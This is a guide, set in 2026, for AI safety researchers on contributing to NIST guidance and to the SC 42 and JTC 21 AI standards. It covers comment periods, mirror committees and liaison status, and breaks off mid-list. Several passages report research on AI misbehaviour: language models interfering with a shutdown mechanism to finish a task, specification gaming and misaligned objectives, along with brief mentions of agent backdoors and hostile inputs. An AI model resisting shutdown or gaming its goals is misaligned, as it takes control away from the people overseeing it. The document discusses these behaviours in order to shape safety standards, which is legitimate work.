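# How AI safety researchers can contribute to NIST, ISO/IEC SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, and which routes have worked

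## How NIST, SC 42 and JTC 21 produce their documents

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as test a toy or, more recently, manage the risks of an AI system. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck from March 2026, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document settled by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus does not require unanimity, only that no important party maintains its opposition on a point of substance. Standards are not binding in themselves, but laws refer to them, buyers write them into contracts and auditors certify companies against them. AI safety researchers therefore have a practical reason to want their findings, such as how to test models for dangerous abilities, included in standards.

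The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ISO/IEC SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 write many of the AI documents that regulators and companies rely on. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce whose staff do measurement research and publish guidance.

SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its voting members are countries, each represented by a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States.

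JTC 21 is the European counterpart. According to the European Commission, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021. Much of its work supports the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its members, too, are national standards bodies.

### Guidelines, international standards and harmonised standards

NIST's AI documents are mostly guidance. They are free to download, and no company has to comply with them. NIST staff draft them, often under their own names, and NIST alone decides the final text. The documents have influence because others use them. Later standards cite the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to handling AI risk, and NIST has published tables that match the framework's parts to those of other frameworks.

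Experts nominated by national bodies draft each SC 42 standard in a working group. Countries then vote on it, and the finished text appears under the names of ISO and IEC with no byline. The standards are voluntary, and readers normally have to buy them. A company may pay an auditor to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems (the policies and routines by which an organisation governs its AI), but the certificate gives it no automatic standing under the AI Act.

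A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Experts draft it much as they would in SC 42, but after publication the Commission reviews the text and, if it reflects the law well enough, adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission described this sequence in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may instead show compliance another way, at its own risk.

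A standard gives its users a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once its reference is published in the Official Journal, which can happen months after the standard itself is published. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures by which a provider of AI systems keeps its products within the law. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, already promised presumption of conformity to users of the British edition, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the European publication a week later. The Official Journal reference came only in October, so companies that followed EN 18286 in the months before had no presumption of conformity. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard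 became applicable on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

Harmonised standards cost money too, even as drafts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists the German draft of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the final version for sale. A researcher needs both texts to check whether a comment changed anything, whereas NIST's drafts and final versions are free.

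### The stages of an ISO/IEC standard

ISO and IEC follow the same rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, which set the order of work. In the table, "outsider" means someone without a seat on the committee.

| Stage | Text | What happens | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and enough of them must promise experts | Persuade a national body or a liaison organisation to propose or back the project |
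| Preparatory | Working draft | Nominated experts write the text in a working group | Seek nomination, or supply wording to an expert who has a seat |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies send comments and the working group answers them | Comment through the national mirror committee |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | National bodies vote and comment for twelve weeks | Comment through the national body, which often opens the draft to the public |
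| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no for eight weeks | Very little, because technical changes are over |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC sell the text | Collect evidence for the next revision |

In the table, a mirror committee is the national group that follows SC 42 or JTC 21 and decides the country's comments and votes. A liaison organisation takes part in a committee's work without a vote. People get committee seats through these two kinds of group, and an individual who writes directly to SC 42 cannot expect the working group to deal with the letter.

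Contributors can change less of a document the further it advances. Early on, an expert in the working group can suggest a whole clause, or argue that the document should cover something it leaves out. At the enquiry stage, a useful comment points to a numbered passage, gives the reason for a change and supplies replacement words. The drafting group then accepts, amends or rejects each comment and records why, a step known as comment resolution. If the draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip the final-draft vote, so researchers who wait until then to comment may not get the chance.

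SC 42's technical specifications (TS) and technical reports (TR) have a lower status than International Standards and skip the enquiry stage, so they lack one of the openings in the table. Some of the subjects closest to safety work are in this class. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the July 2026 data sheet of Luxembourg's standards body, lists among SC 42's projects a TS on addressing risks in generative AI and a TS series on functional safety. It also lists full standards in progress on testing AI and on the data to record when reporting AI incidents.

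### The stages of a European harmonised standard

The European process starts when the Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request that names the legal requirements the new standards should cover. The request for the AI Act has ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking a system against the law's requirements). Much of what a researcher might want to argue about at the proposal stage is therefore settled before JTC 21 meets.

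JTC 21's working groups then draft the standard. Commission officials attend plenary, working-group and task-group meetings as counsellors and observers to make sure the text stays in line with the Act, but they do not write it. National standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments on the near-final draft from the public in their own countries. This is the widest opening for outsiders in the European process. After the working group has resolved the comments, national bodies take a formal vote in which larger countries carry more weight. EN 18286 went to enquiry on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*, 2026), and its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. National bodies must then publish the result as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. The same text therefore exists as BS EN 18286 and DIN EN 18286.

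The Commission assesses a standard for citation in the Official Journal only after all these steps. A contribution that makes it through drafting, enquiry and the vote may therefore have no legal effect for months, or may never have any.

### The stages of a NIST document

A typical NIST project begins with a request for information, in which NIST publishes questions and invites written answers. Workshops or listening sessions may follow. NIST staff then release an initial public draft, take comments for a stated period, revise the draft, sometimes issue a second one, and publish the final version. Anyone from any country may comment, without membership or a fee. But NIST has no national delegations or ballots, so a commenter whose argument is rejected cannot pursue it in a vote.

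Not all projects start with a public call. In a bulletin of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released the initial public draft of SP 2400-102e2026, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, with new material on agents. NIST based it on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Comments are open until 18 December, but researchers' first chance to influence the document was to have already published work that NIST would find in its literature review. NIST says another draft, on how to evaluate the "uplift" AI gives people attempting a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

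NIST also takes part in SC 42, as one of many American participants. Its March 2026 slides list work on more than a dozen SC 42 projects, including the incident reporting standard, for which NIST supplies an editor, and two parts of the testing series that deal with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It is also piloting zero drafts, preliminary standards that it writes with public input and plans to hand to a standards body. A finding that first appears in a NIST comment may therefore end up in an international text, though somebody still has to argue for it there.

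A research field's maturity limits all these openings. NIST and its stakeholders have sorted subjects by how ready they are for a standard. They consider terminology and methods of testing and evaluation both urgent and ready. They think datasets for testing need more science first, and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, needs "significant foundational work". A researcher with a new interpretability method will probably do better to publish it and help with definitions than to ask for a standard to require it.

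### How SC 42 texts become European standards

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. IEC and CENELEC signed a similar pact, the Frankfurt Agreement, in 2016. Both agreements matter because SC 42 belongs jointly to ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 to CEN and CENELEC.

A text can become both an international and a European standard in two main ways. JTC 21 can put a finished SC 42 standard to a European vote, unchanged or with European additions. Alternatively, the two sides can run one project in parallel. One committee leads the drafting, both systems hold the enquiry and final vote at about the same time, and the approved text appears in both catalogues. Parallel voting is the norm for IEC work under the Frankfurt Agreement. An adopted text keeps its number and gains a prefix, so ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology, became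 EN ISO/IEC 22989. A European standard may also refer to an international one for a definition or a method.

One accepted clause can therefore reach two continents, but the AI Act limits this effect. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC gives an SC 42 text European status but not presumption of conformity, which still depends on the Commission's request and citation. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but it found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. In the Luxembourg list, JTC 21's drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets also carry European numbers. SC 42 has its own projects on logging and human oversight, so a researcher with a finding on either subject may have to present it twice, to drafting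 groups with different purposes.

### The position in December 2026

According to the Luxembourg body, in July 2026 SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development. These counts include technical reports and specifications, and only part of JTC 21's programme responds to the AI Act request.

That part is late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to an October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). At the time of that update, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. Partly because the standards were missing, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, of 8 July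 2026. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

The delay gives researchers more time to influence drafts, but mostly drafts about high-risk applications. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard on them. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. Much frontier safety research is about these models, so there is no obvious harmonised standard yet that could use its findings.

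On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers all executive departments and agencies, though Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some still write "AI". NIST had renamed its long-standing AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September. In NIST's current documents "SI system" means what "AI system" meant before and does not imply superhuman abilities.

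NIST's centre for AI evaluation has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current name but no date for the second change. The September order makes early autumn 2026 most likely, and NIST was using the new name by November. Researchers searching NIST's calls for comment should try both the old and new terms. They should also expect many wording changes that no commenter asked for when they compare an older draft with a newer text.

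### When a contribution is traceable

People can be allowed to contribute to a document without doing so, and can contribute without changing its text. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, reports that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. There is no reason to doubt this, but the statement includes no example of a clause that changed as a result.

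In this report, a contribution is traceable if it meets three conditions. First, the research must have been public before the draft in which the content appears. Second, the published text must contain something distinctive of that research, such as a definition, a category in a taxonomy or a step in a test procedure; a shared topic is not enough. Third, a public record must connect the two. The researcher may be a named author or editor, the document may cite the work, a published comment may have asked for the change, or the drafters may have given the research as their reason.

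The third condition is needed because a resemblance between a recommendation and the final text is weak evidence of influence. The law often dictates the content. Someone who urged human oversight and logging in 2022 would find both in JTC 21's programme today because the Commission's request names them. Drafters also read widely, and an idea in one paper usually appears in several others. A group that submits forty recommendations can expect a few to match the final text even if nobody read them, and it will naturally remember those few. Researchers can also pick up vocabulary from a draft they have read, in which case the influence runs the other way.

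One way to weigh a match between a document and earlier research is to compare how likely the match would be if the drafters had used the research with how likely it would be if they had never seen it. Advice to "test the system before release" is about equally likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of influence. An unusual five-part classification with the same labels is much more likely if the drafters used the research, but the drafters and the researcher may still have drawn on a common source, so a citation or comment file is needed to settle the question.

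The test will miss real contributions that leave no record, such as a change to a clause that an expert suggested to the editor in conversation. SC 42 and JTC 21 do not normally publish their working drafts and comment files, and their standards name no individual authors. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November for more openness in how these standards are developed. NIST, by contrast, often names its authors and cites its sources. If more contributions can be traced at NIST than in the two committees, some of the difference will be due to NIST's better records rather than greater influence.

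## Official procedures at NIST: requests for information, drafts and workshops

Outsiders can put research in front of NIST's drafters by six routes. As with ISO standards, the earlier ones usually offer more room.

| Route | Who can use it | What they submit | When it falls | Are submissions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Anyone | Written answers to NIST's questions | Usually before drafting | Yes, in full, for the 2026 request on AI agents |
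| Draft open for comment | Anyone | Comments on particular passages | Once a text exists | Not always, though NIST may release them |
| Workshop or listening session | Registered participants, or organisations that NIST selects | Spoken views, sometimes after a short written pitch | Usually before drafting | At most as a summary |
| Public working session | Anyone who registers | Reactions to changes that staff propose | Between drafts | As themes |
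| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that sign an agreement | Expertise, data, models or facilities | Throughout | The full list of activities goes to members |
| Visiting post or co-authorship | People whom NIST hosts or invites | Research and draft text | During drafting | The document names its authors |

NIST does not have to respond to individual submissions made through any of these routes. US agencies must generally respond to the significant points in public comments when they issue binding regulations, but this duty does not apply to NIST's guidance because it is voluntary.

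### Requests for information

The most useful recent example for safety researchers is NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which was open for 60 days, from 8 January to 9 March. NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, asked for evidence on agents that can make lasting changes to external systems, such as by editing files or sending payments. It excluded general material on chatbots and on the use of agents in cyberattacks.

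Within that scope, NIST named three kinds of risk: hostile data fed to an agent by an attacker, a backdoor planted in the underlying model, and harmful behavior by a model that nobody has tampered with. NIST's examples of the third kind were specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author did not intend) and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Alignment research was therefore relevant if respondents tied it to the security of agents.

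The request had 24 lettered questions, and NIST marked nine as priorities for respondents with little time. Those nine covered threats unique to agents, how the threats are changing, technical controls, relevant cybersecurity guidelines, ways to assess security, and ways to restrict, reverse and monitor what agents do. They did not include a question about where future research should go. A researcher with one good result would have done best to submit it in answer to a priority question, such as 3(a) on methods for finding threats during development.

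NIST accepted answers only through the federal government's online comment portal. It asked respondents to say which questions they were answering and to attach copies of any research that was not widely available. It also promised to post every relevant comment unredacted. A comment therefore leaves a dated public record, which is useful to anyone who later wants to show influence. For the same reason, it is the wrong place for details of an unpatched vulnerability.

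The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, followed NIST's format closely, organising its answer by the numbered topics and putting the priority questions first. It cited work by Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down, and argued that solving these problems would make the public and companies more confident about adopting agents. This framing was sensible because CAISI had given slow adoption as one of its reasons for asking.

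In May, NIST replied to the respondents collectively in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. They found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that familiar cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Such a summary favours points that many respondents made, so an unusual result from a single laboratory can easily be overlooked. But the filings are public, so others can analyse them directly, as the Technology Policy Institute (2026) did.

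The people who read the answers also write guidance. Peter Cihon, the contact named in the request, and Maia Hamin are both authors of the summary. Hamin is also an author of the November draft on attacks against machine-learning systems. A good answer can reach someone drafting a related document, even if nobody cites it.

### Drafts open for comment

By the time NIST releases an initial public draft, the structure is largely in place, and commenters mostly ask for changes within it. NIST sometimes consults earlier. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how AI agents should prove their identity and get permissions, with comments due by 2 April 2026, according to a client note by the law firm Pillsbury (2026). It also took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025), by Megas,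 Cuthill and colleagues. The profile gives guidance on applying NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Because a preliminary draft comes before the initial public draft, commenters can still hope to change whole sections.

CAISI and its successor issued two drafts in 2026 that are directly relevant to how researchers test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on AI 800-2, a guide to evaluating language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened SP 2400-801 for comment on 24 November. An uplift study typically compares people who attempt a task with an AI system's help against those who attempt it without.

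The uplift draft is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February, but the attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102e2026, is open for only 39. The difference matters to a team that needs to run an analysis before commenting. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), an earlier draft of the same taxonomy, was open for almost seven months. A researcher with data from uplift trials should probably put the uplift draft first, because it is the initial version of a new document, while the taxonomy has been through several editions and its basic scheme is unlikely to change much.

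NIST handles comments differently depending on the document. NIST (2022) said in a cybersecurity draft that it would incorporate comments "to the extent practicable" and that submissions would become part of the public record. The 2023 taxonomy draft included a notice about the release of comments. Neither statement guarantees that NIST will post the comments online or explain what it did with each one.

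### A hypothetical comment on the attack taxonomy

The current draft is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors. The comment discussed here is hypothetical, and its proposed wording is only an illustration.

The draft's abstract describes a hierarchy built from types of machine-learning method, stages of attack, and "attacker goals, objectives, capabilities, and knowledge". Every harm in this hierarchy begins with an attacker, and the commenter thinks readers could mistake the hierarchy for a complete list of the ways an agent can threaten security. Before writing, the commenter should search the body and glossary for a statement of scope. If there is one, the comment need only ask for the abstract to match it. A comment on the body should give the page and section. If it concerns an attack on agents, it should also give the entry in the new index of agent attacks,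 which NIST added partly so that people could refer to precise points.

The commenter can cite two pieces of evidence. In its January request, NIST listed misbehaviour by uncompromised models as a separate security risk. In Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, without any attacker involved. The comment should say which models the experimenters used, how often the behaviour occurred and how artificial the setting was, because a reviewer who finds an undisclosed weakness in the evidence has an easy reason to dismiss the whole comment.

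**Propose replacement wording.** The commenter asks NIST to add two sentences after the description of the hierarchy:

> The taxonomy covers only harm that an attacker causes. Developers should separately assess harmful actions that an AI system takes without an attacker, such as exploiting a flaw in its instructions.

The request is deliberately limited to a two-sentence note on scope. A new chapter on misaligned agents would change the subject of a document about attacks, and its authors could reasonably refuse to add one. The note could also influence other documents, because NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, whose drafters might otherwise repeat the omission without noticing it.

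The commenter should email the comment by the end of 18 December. The mail link on the draft's page fills in the subject line "Comments on SP 2400-102e2026 initial public draft". Someone with several comments should keep them separate, so that staff can accept one and reject another. NIST provides a form for this with some drafts, as it did in October for its information security handbook (NIST, 2026). The commenter should also post a dated copy publicly the same day, in case NIST never publishes the comment.

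When the final version appears, the commenter can compare its abstract with the earlier one. If the new abstract includes a similar note, the public comment provides the link needed to trace the contribution. This would be only moderate evidence of influence, because NIST staff could have taken the same point from their own January request.

### NIST staff decide the text

NIST holds no ballots, so nobody outside the agency can require it to adopt a change, even one that most commenters support. Its internal Editorial Review Board approves finished publications, but commenters have no seat on it.

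NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) shows how these routes fit together. Staff issued a request for information in December 2023 and received more than 65 comments on AI standards. They held listening sessions with governments, companies, academics and civil society, consulted other agencies and released a draft in April 2024. They then revised it in response to 57 comments and a discussion with the consortium, and the board approved the plan on 25 July. NIST reports that the comments led to revisions, but not which comments led to which changes.

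NIST also chooses the questions. In 2026 it asked about agent security and barriers to adoption, but its January request left out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. An outsider can still write about an omitted subject, but staff drafting to a fixed remit have little reason to use the material. The remit follows the administration's priorities, which a technical argument is unlikely to change.

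Commenters have some leverage because NIST wants people to use its documents. In the 2024 plan, NIST reasoned that organisations adopt voluntary standards they find practical and useful, and that standards written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even incoherent. Commenters can address both concerns by showing that a recommended test gives misleading results and proposing a better one, whereas only asking for stricter rules addresses neither.

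### Workshops, listening sessions and working sessions

NIST's live events vary in how much a safety researcher can contribute, and the April 2026 listening sessions were a poor fit for most. According to NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, the centre sought organisations with experience in healthcare, finance or education. Places were limited, and each organisation had until 31 March to submit no more than one page on what was holding back its own use of AI. A researcher without an organisation in one of these sectors did not qualify, though a hospital team that had found a diagnostic agent unreliable in testing could have raised a safety point.

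The sessions provided input to a project on adoption. In May, Stevie Bergman, who leads applied systems at the centre, said that people who deploy AI need to be able to evaluate which system suits their use, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). Safety researchers can supply evaluation methods, but the comment period on AI 800-2 would have been a better opportunity to do so.

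The incident management workshop of 14 May was broader, covering cyberattacks on AI systems and also harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, including many of the failures that safety researchers study. It drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November. NIST published the results as an internal report, IR 8621, less than six months after the workshop.

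IR 8621 records participants' views and gaps in current practice, so a point that appears in it is not yet guidance on handling incidents. NIST says it could follow the report with an update of its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and possibly with new resources to help model developers prepare. It also lists monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. For a researcher who has studied, for example, which logs investigators need after an agent misbehaves, the SP 800-61 update is the document to watch, and the best time to write to the team is before a draft exists.

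Public working sessions bring participants closer to the drafting. For the Cyber AI Profile, NIST runs a "community of interest", an open group that discusses the document as it develops. For a three-hour online session on 28 April, NIST (2026) gave participants an essay that proposed how to handle two topics raised in feedback. Participants could react to a specific change before staff wrote it into the next draft. NIST (2026) opened online registration for the series, asked people to read the draft and the essay first, and took feedback by email at any time from those who could not attend.

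In slides for the sessions, NIST (2026) says this group's summer 2025 meetings refined the cybersecurity priorities for each of the profile's focus areas, and that comments on the preliminary draft informed the profile's further development. These are the organisers' own accounts of the group as a whole, so they are weak evidence of what any one participant achieved. They do show that staff consulted the same people several times, which gives a regular participant more than one chance to make a point.

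### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST's AI consortium still admits members. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, and called for new members. According to the application page, last updated on 20 October, NIST accepts letters of interest at any time and will probably review them twice a year. The first review was due to begin in June.

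Membership is for organisations, so an independent researcher needs a university, company or nonprofit to apply. The letter must describe the organisation's role, its expertise and the products, data or other capabilities it would bring. It must not contain proprietary information. NIST selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Successful applicants sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data but the laboratory does not pay the partner. NIST may make a different agreement with organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes.

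Six task groups do the work. Three look most relevant to safety research:

- One develops methods of AI evaluation and identifies open questions in the field.
- One covers chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the consortium's earlier form.
- One works on a zero draft about testing and evaluation.

The other groups deal with annotating AI risks, documentation templates and the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis.

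Members get earlier and closer access than commenters do. They receive the full list of activities and work directly with NIST staff. For the 2024 standards plan, they discussed a draft as a group while the public sent comments. Members commit staff time, and NIST does not guarantee that it will use what they offer. A small safety organisation should probably join only if one of the task groups is already doing work the organisation would do anyway. If it only wants to change a paragraph, commenting takes much less time.

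### Visiting posts and co-authorship

A researcher can also work inside NIST, but *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six teams at NIST's AI centre as not hiring. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, although other forms of engagement may allow different arrangements.

The centre's applied systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, through which the National Academies place researchers in federal laboratories. The program takes applications in February and August cycles. The team runs uplift studies and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should, so the work suits someone with a background in evaluation. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits.

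Others write for NIST without leaving their employers. The draft attack taxonomy has five authors, three of whom work outside NIST: Alina Oprea at Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce at the company ElevenLabs and Xander Davies at the UK AI Security Institute. All three also co-wrote the previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the Cyber AI Profile's nine authors come from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

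Co-authors can add a definition or category to the text themselves, while a commenter has to persuade someone else to add it. Places on these teams seem to come by invitation, and the taxonomy has tended to keep the same authors from one edition to the next. An outsider hoping to join would do well to publish work that the team needs and send useful comments on the current draft, so that the people who might invite them at least know their name.

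## Official rules on committee seats: national mirror committees and liaison organisations

Anyone can send NIST a comment, but SC 42 and JTC 21 deal mainly with people who hold seats. To get a seat, a researcher usually applies to the national standards body, joins its mirror committee for AI and asks the body to nominate them to a working group. They can instead go through a liaison organisation.

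The rules for SC 42 changed this autumn. ISO (2026) notified its committees on 1 May that a single new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives would replace the old one and its supplements on 5 October. One of those supplements covered JTC 1, SC 42's parent joint committee, so older guides to joining SC 42 may be out of date.

### Joining through a national standards body

Under the new Directives, published by ISO/IEC (2026), each national body organises its own country's input and must take account of all relevant interests there. Entry terms are therefore a national matter, and a researcher should settle a few points with the body before applying:

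- Does one mirror committee follow both SC 42 and JTC 21, or are there two?
- Can individuals join, or only organisations?
- What does membership cost, and do universities or nonprofits pay less?
- How soon can a new member seek nomination to a working group?

A researcher's country also determines which committees they can reach. BSI, DIN, France's AFNOR and Luxembourg's standards body belong to both the international and the European systems, so their members can seek nomination to SC 42 and JTC 21. ANSI belongs only to the international system, so an American researcher can reach SC 42 through it but would need another route into JTC 21, such as a European liaison organisation.

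Countries join SC 42 as either participating or observing members. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, and can appoint experts to working groups. Observing members receive committee documents, comment and attend meetings, but cannot appoint working-group experts. A researcher in an observing country can influence the country's comments and its votes on late drafts, but cannot help write a standard unless a liaison organisation appoints them or the country becomes a participating member.

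Small countries may be more open to newcomers than large ones. A participating member can be demoted to observer if it fails to vote on a ballot, or if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts appointed, so a national body with few AI specialists has good reason to welcome a volunteer who will read drafts and attend meetings.

For drafting, the most important step is nomination to a working group, and it is increasingly the only step that matters. Under the new rules, every SC 42 project must belong to a working group, and committees have until April 2027 to move existing projects into one. When a committee sets up a new group, it gives national bodies six weeks to appoint experts and may limit how many each country sends. Someone who joins the mirror committee only after hearing about a new group may well miss the deadline.

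A seat is also a long commitment. ISO now gives most projects 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to a year for an International Standard. Convenors, who chair working groups, must report persistently inactive experts. If the national body gives no satisfactory answer, ISO or IEC removes the expert, and the country cannot reappoint that person to the same group for a year.

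A researcher who has only one result to present may not need a seat. A convenor can invite a named guest with relevant expertise to up to two meetings, after notifying the guest's national body. A guest who wants to keep attending must then become an expert in the normal way. Two meetings may be enough to explain, for example, a new method of measuring how often an agent exceeds its permissions, and to hand over draft wording, but the guest will not be there to defend that wording when comments arrive a year later.

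The EU helps some European experts with the cost. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the StandICT.eu fellowship programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts, or roughly €8,000 each. That could cover travel and some working time, but not a salary for the life of a project. The Commission said the next call would focus on AI and harmonised standards.

### Drafting, commenting and voting

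A working-group seat does not carry a vote, a point newcomers easily miss. One group writes the draft, another agrees a country's comments, and a third casts that country's vote, though some people may belong to more than one group.

Working-group experts write the draft. They serve in a personal capacity, so an expert nominated by DIN may argue for a clause that DIN's mirror committee dislikes. The group works by consensus and sends its text to the parent committee as a recommendation. In its internal regulations, CEN-CENELEC (2026) advises experts to know the national positions, because countries may otherwise reject the draft later.

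Each country's mirror committee agrees on the national comment, so a researcher has to persuade its other members, who may include companies that would have to follow the standard. National delegates then present the agreed position at meetings of the full committee. A European committee normally allows each country at most three delegates, and in a joint committee such as JTC 21 each country has a single delegation. The same person might give their own opinion in a working group and then present a different national position to the full committee.

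Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Most SC 42 committee decisions need a simple majority of the participating members that vote. The threshold for European standards is higher. Where CEN runs the ballot, at least 55% of the votes must be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A researcher on a national mirror committee is one of the members who decide how that country votes.

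A researcher who finds that a test in a draft makes unsafe systems look safe can first propose a better test in the working group. If the group declines, they can ask their mirror committee to submit the proposal as a national comment, which the drafters have to resolve. If that also fails, they can ask the committee to vote against the draft. In the European system, a country that votes no must give its reasons, so a clear technical write-up is useful to the national body. Each step requires agreement from more people who know less about the test, so the working group is the best place to get the change accepted.

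While a draft is out for ballot or comment, both systems forbid formally discussing it at official meetings or circulating positions on it through official IT tools. The ban does not explicitly cover private conversations, but a researcher who hopes to win over several countries would do better to start before the ballot opens.

### Liaison status in SC 42 and JTC 21

A liaison organisation's category determines what it may do. The Directives list the categories for SC 42, and CEN-CENELEC Guide 25, *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), lists those for JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC updated Guide 25 in February 2025 and kept the same categories.

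| Status | Who qualifies | What it allows | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, category A | Nonprofit membership organisations that are worldwide or cover a broad region | Attending meetings, commenting, proposing projects and appointing experts, who may lead projects | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote |
| SC 42, category B | Intergovernmental organisations | Reading documents, observing and commenting | The same |
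| SC 42, category C | Nonprofits with relevant expertise | Full participation in one working group, but not leading it or its projects | The same |
| JTC 21 liaison | European organisations, consortia and funded research projects with members in at least four CEN or CENELEC countries | Observing the committee, reading working documents and appointing working-group experts | JTC 21 and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC |
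| JTC 21 partner | Organisations that represent a large part of a European sector or group of stakeholders | The same, and observing the governing bodies | The general assemblies of CEN and CENELEC |

Category C is probably the realistic choice for a safety institute, because category A requires a broad membership that few research organisations have. Category C applicants must still have a process for consulting stakeholders and reaching decisions by consensus, which a laboratory may have to create if its director currently sets its positions. Category C representatives speak officially for their organisation, so they have less freedom than experts from countries and category A organisations, who speak for themselves.

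An organisation applies to SC 42 in four steps:

1. It contacts the committee's officers, then sends an application form to the central office of ISO or IEC, with copies to the officers.
2. The central office checks that the organisation is eligible and consults the national body in the country of its headquarters.
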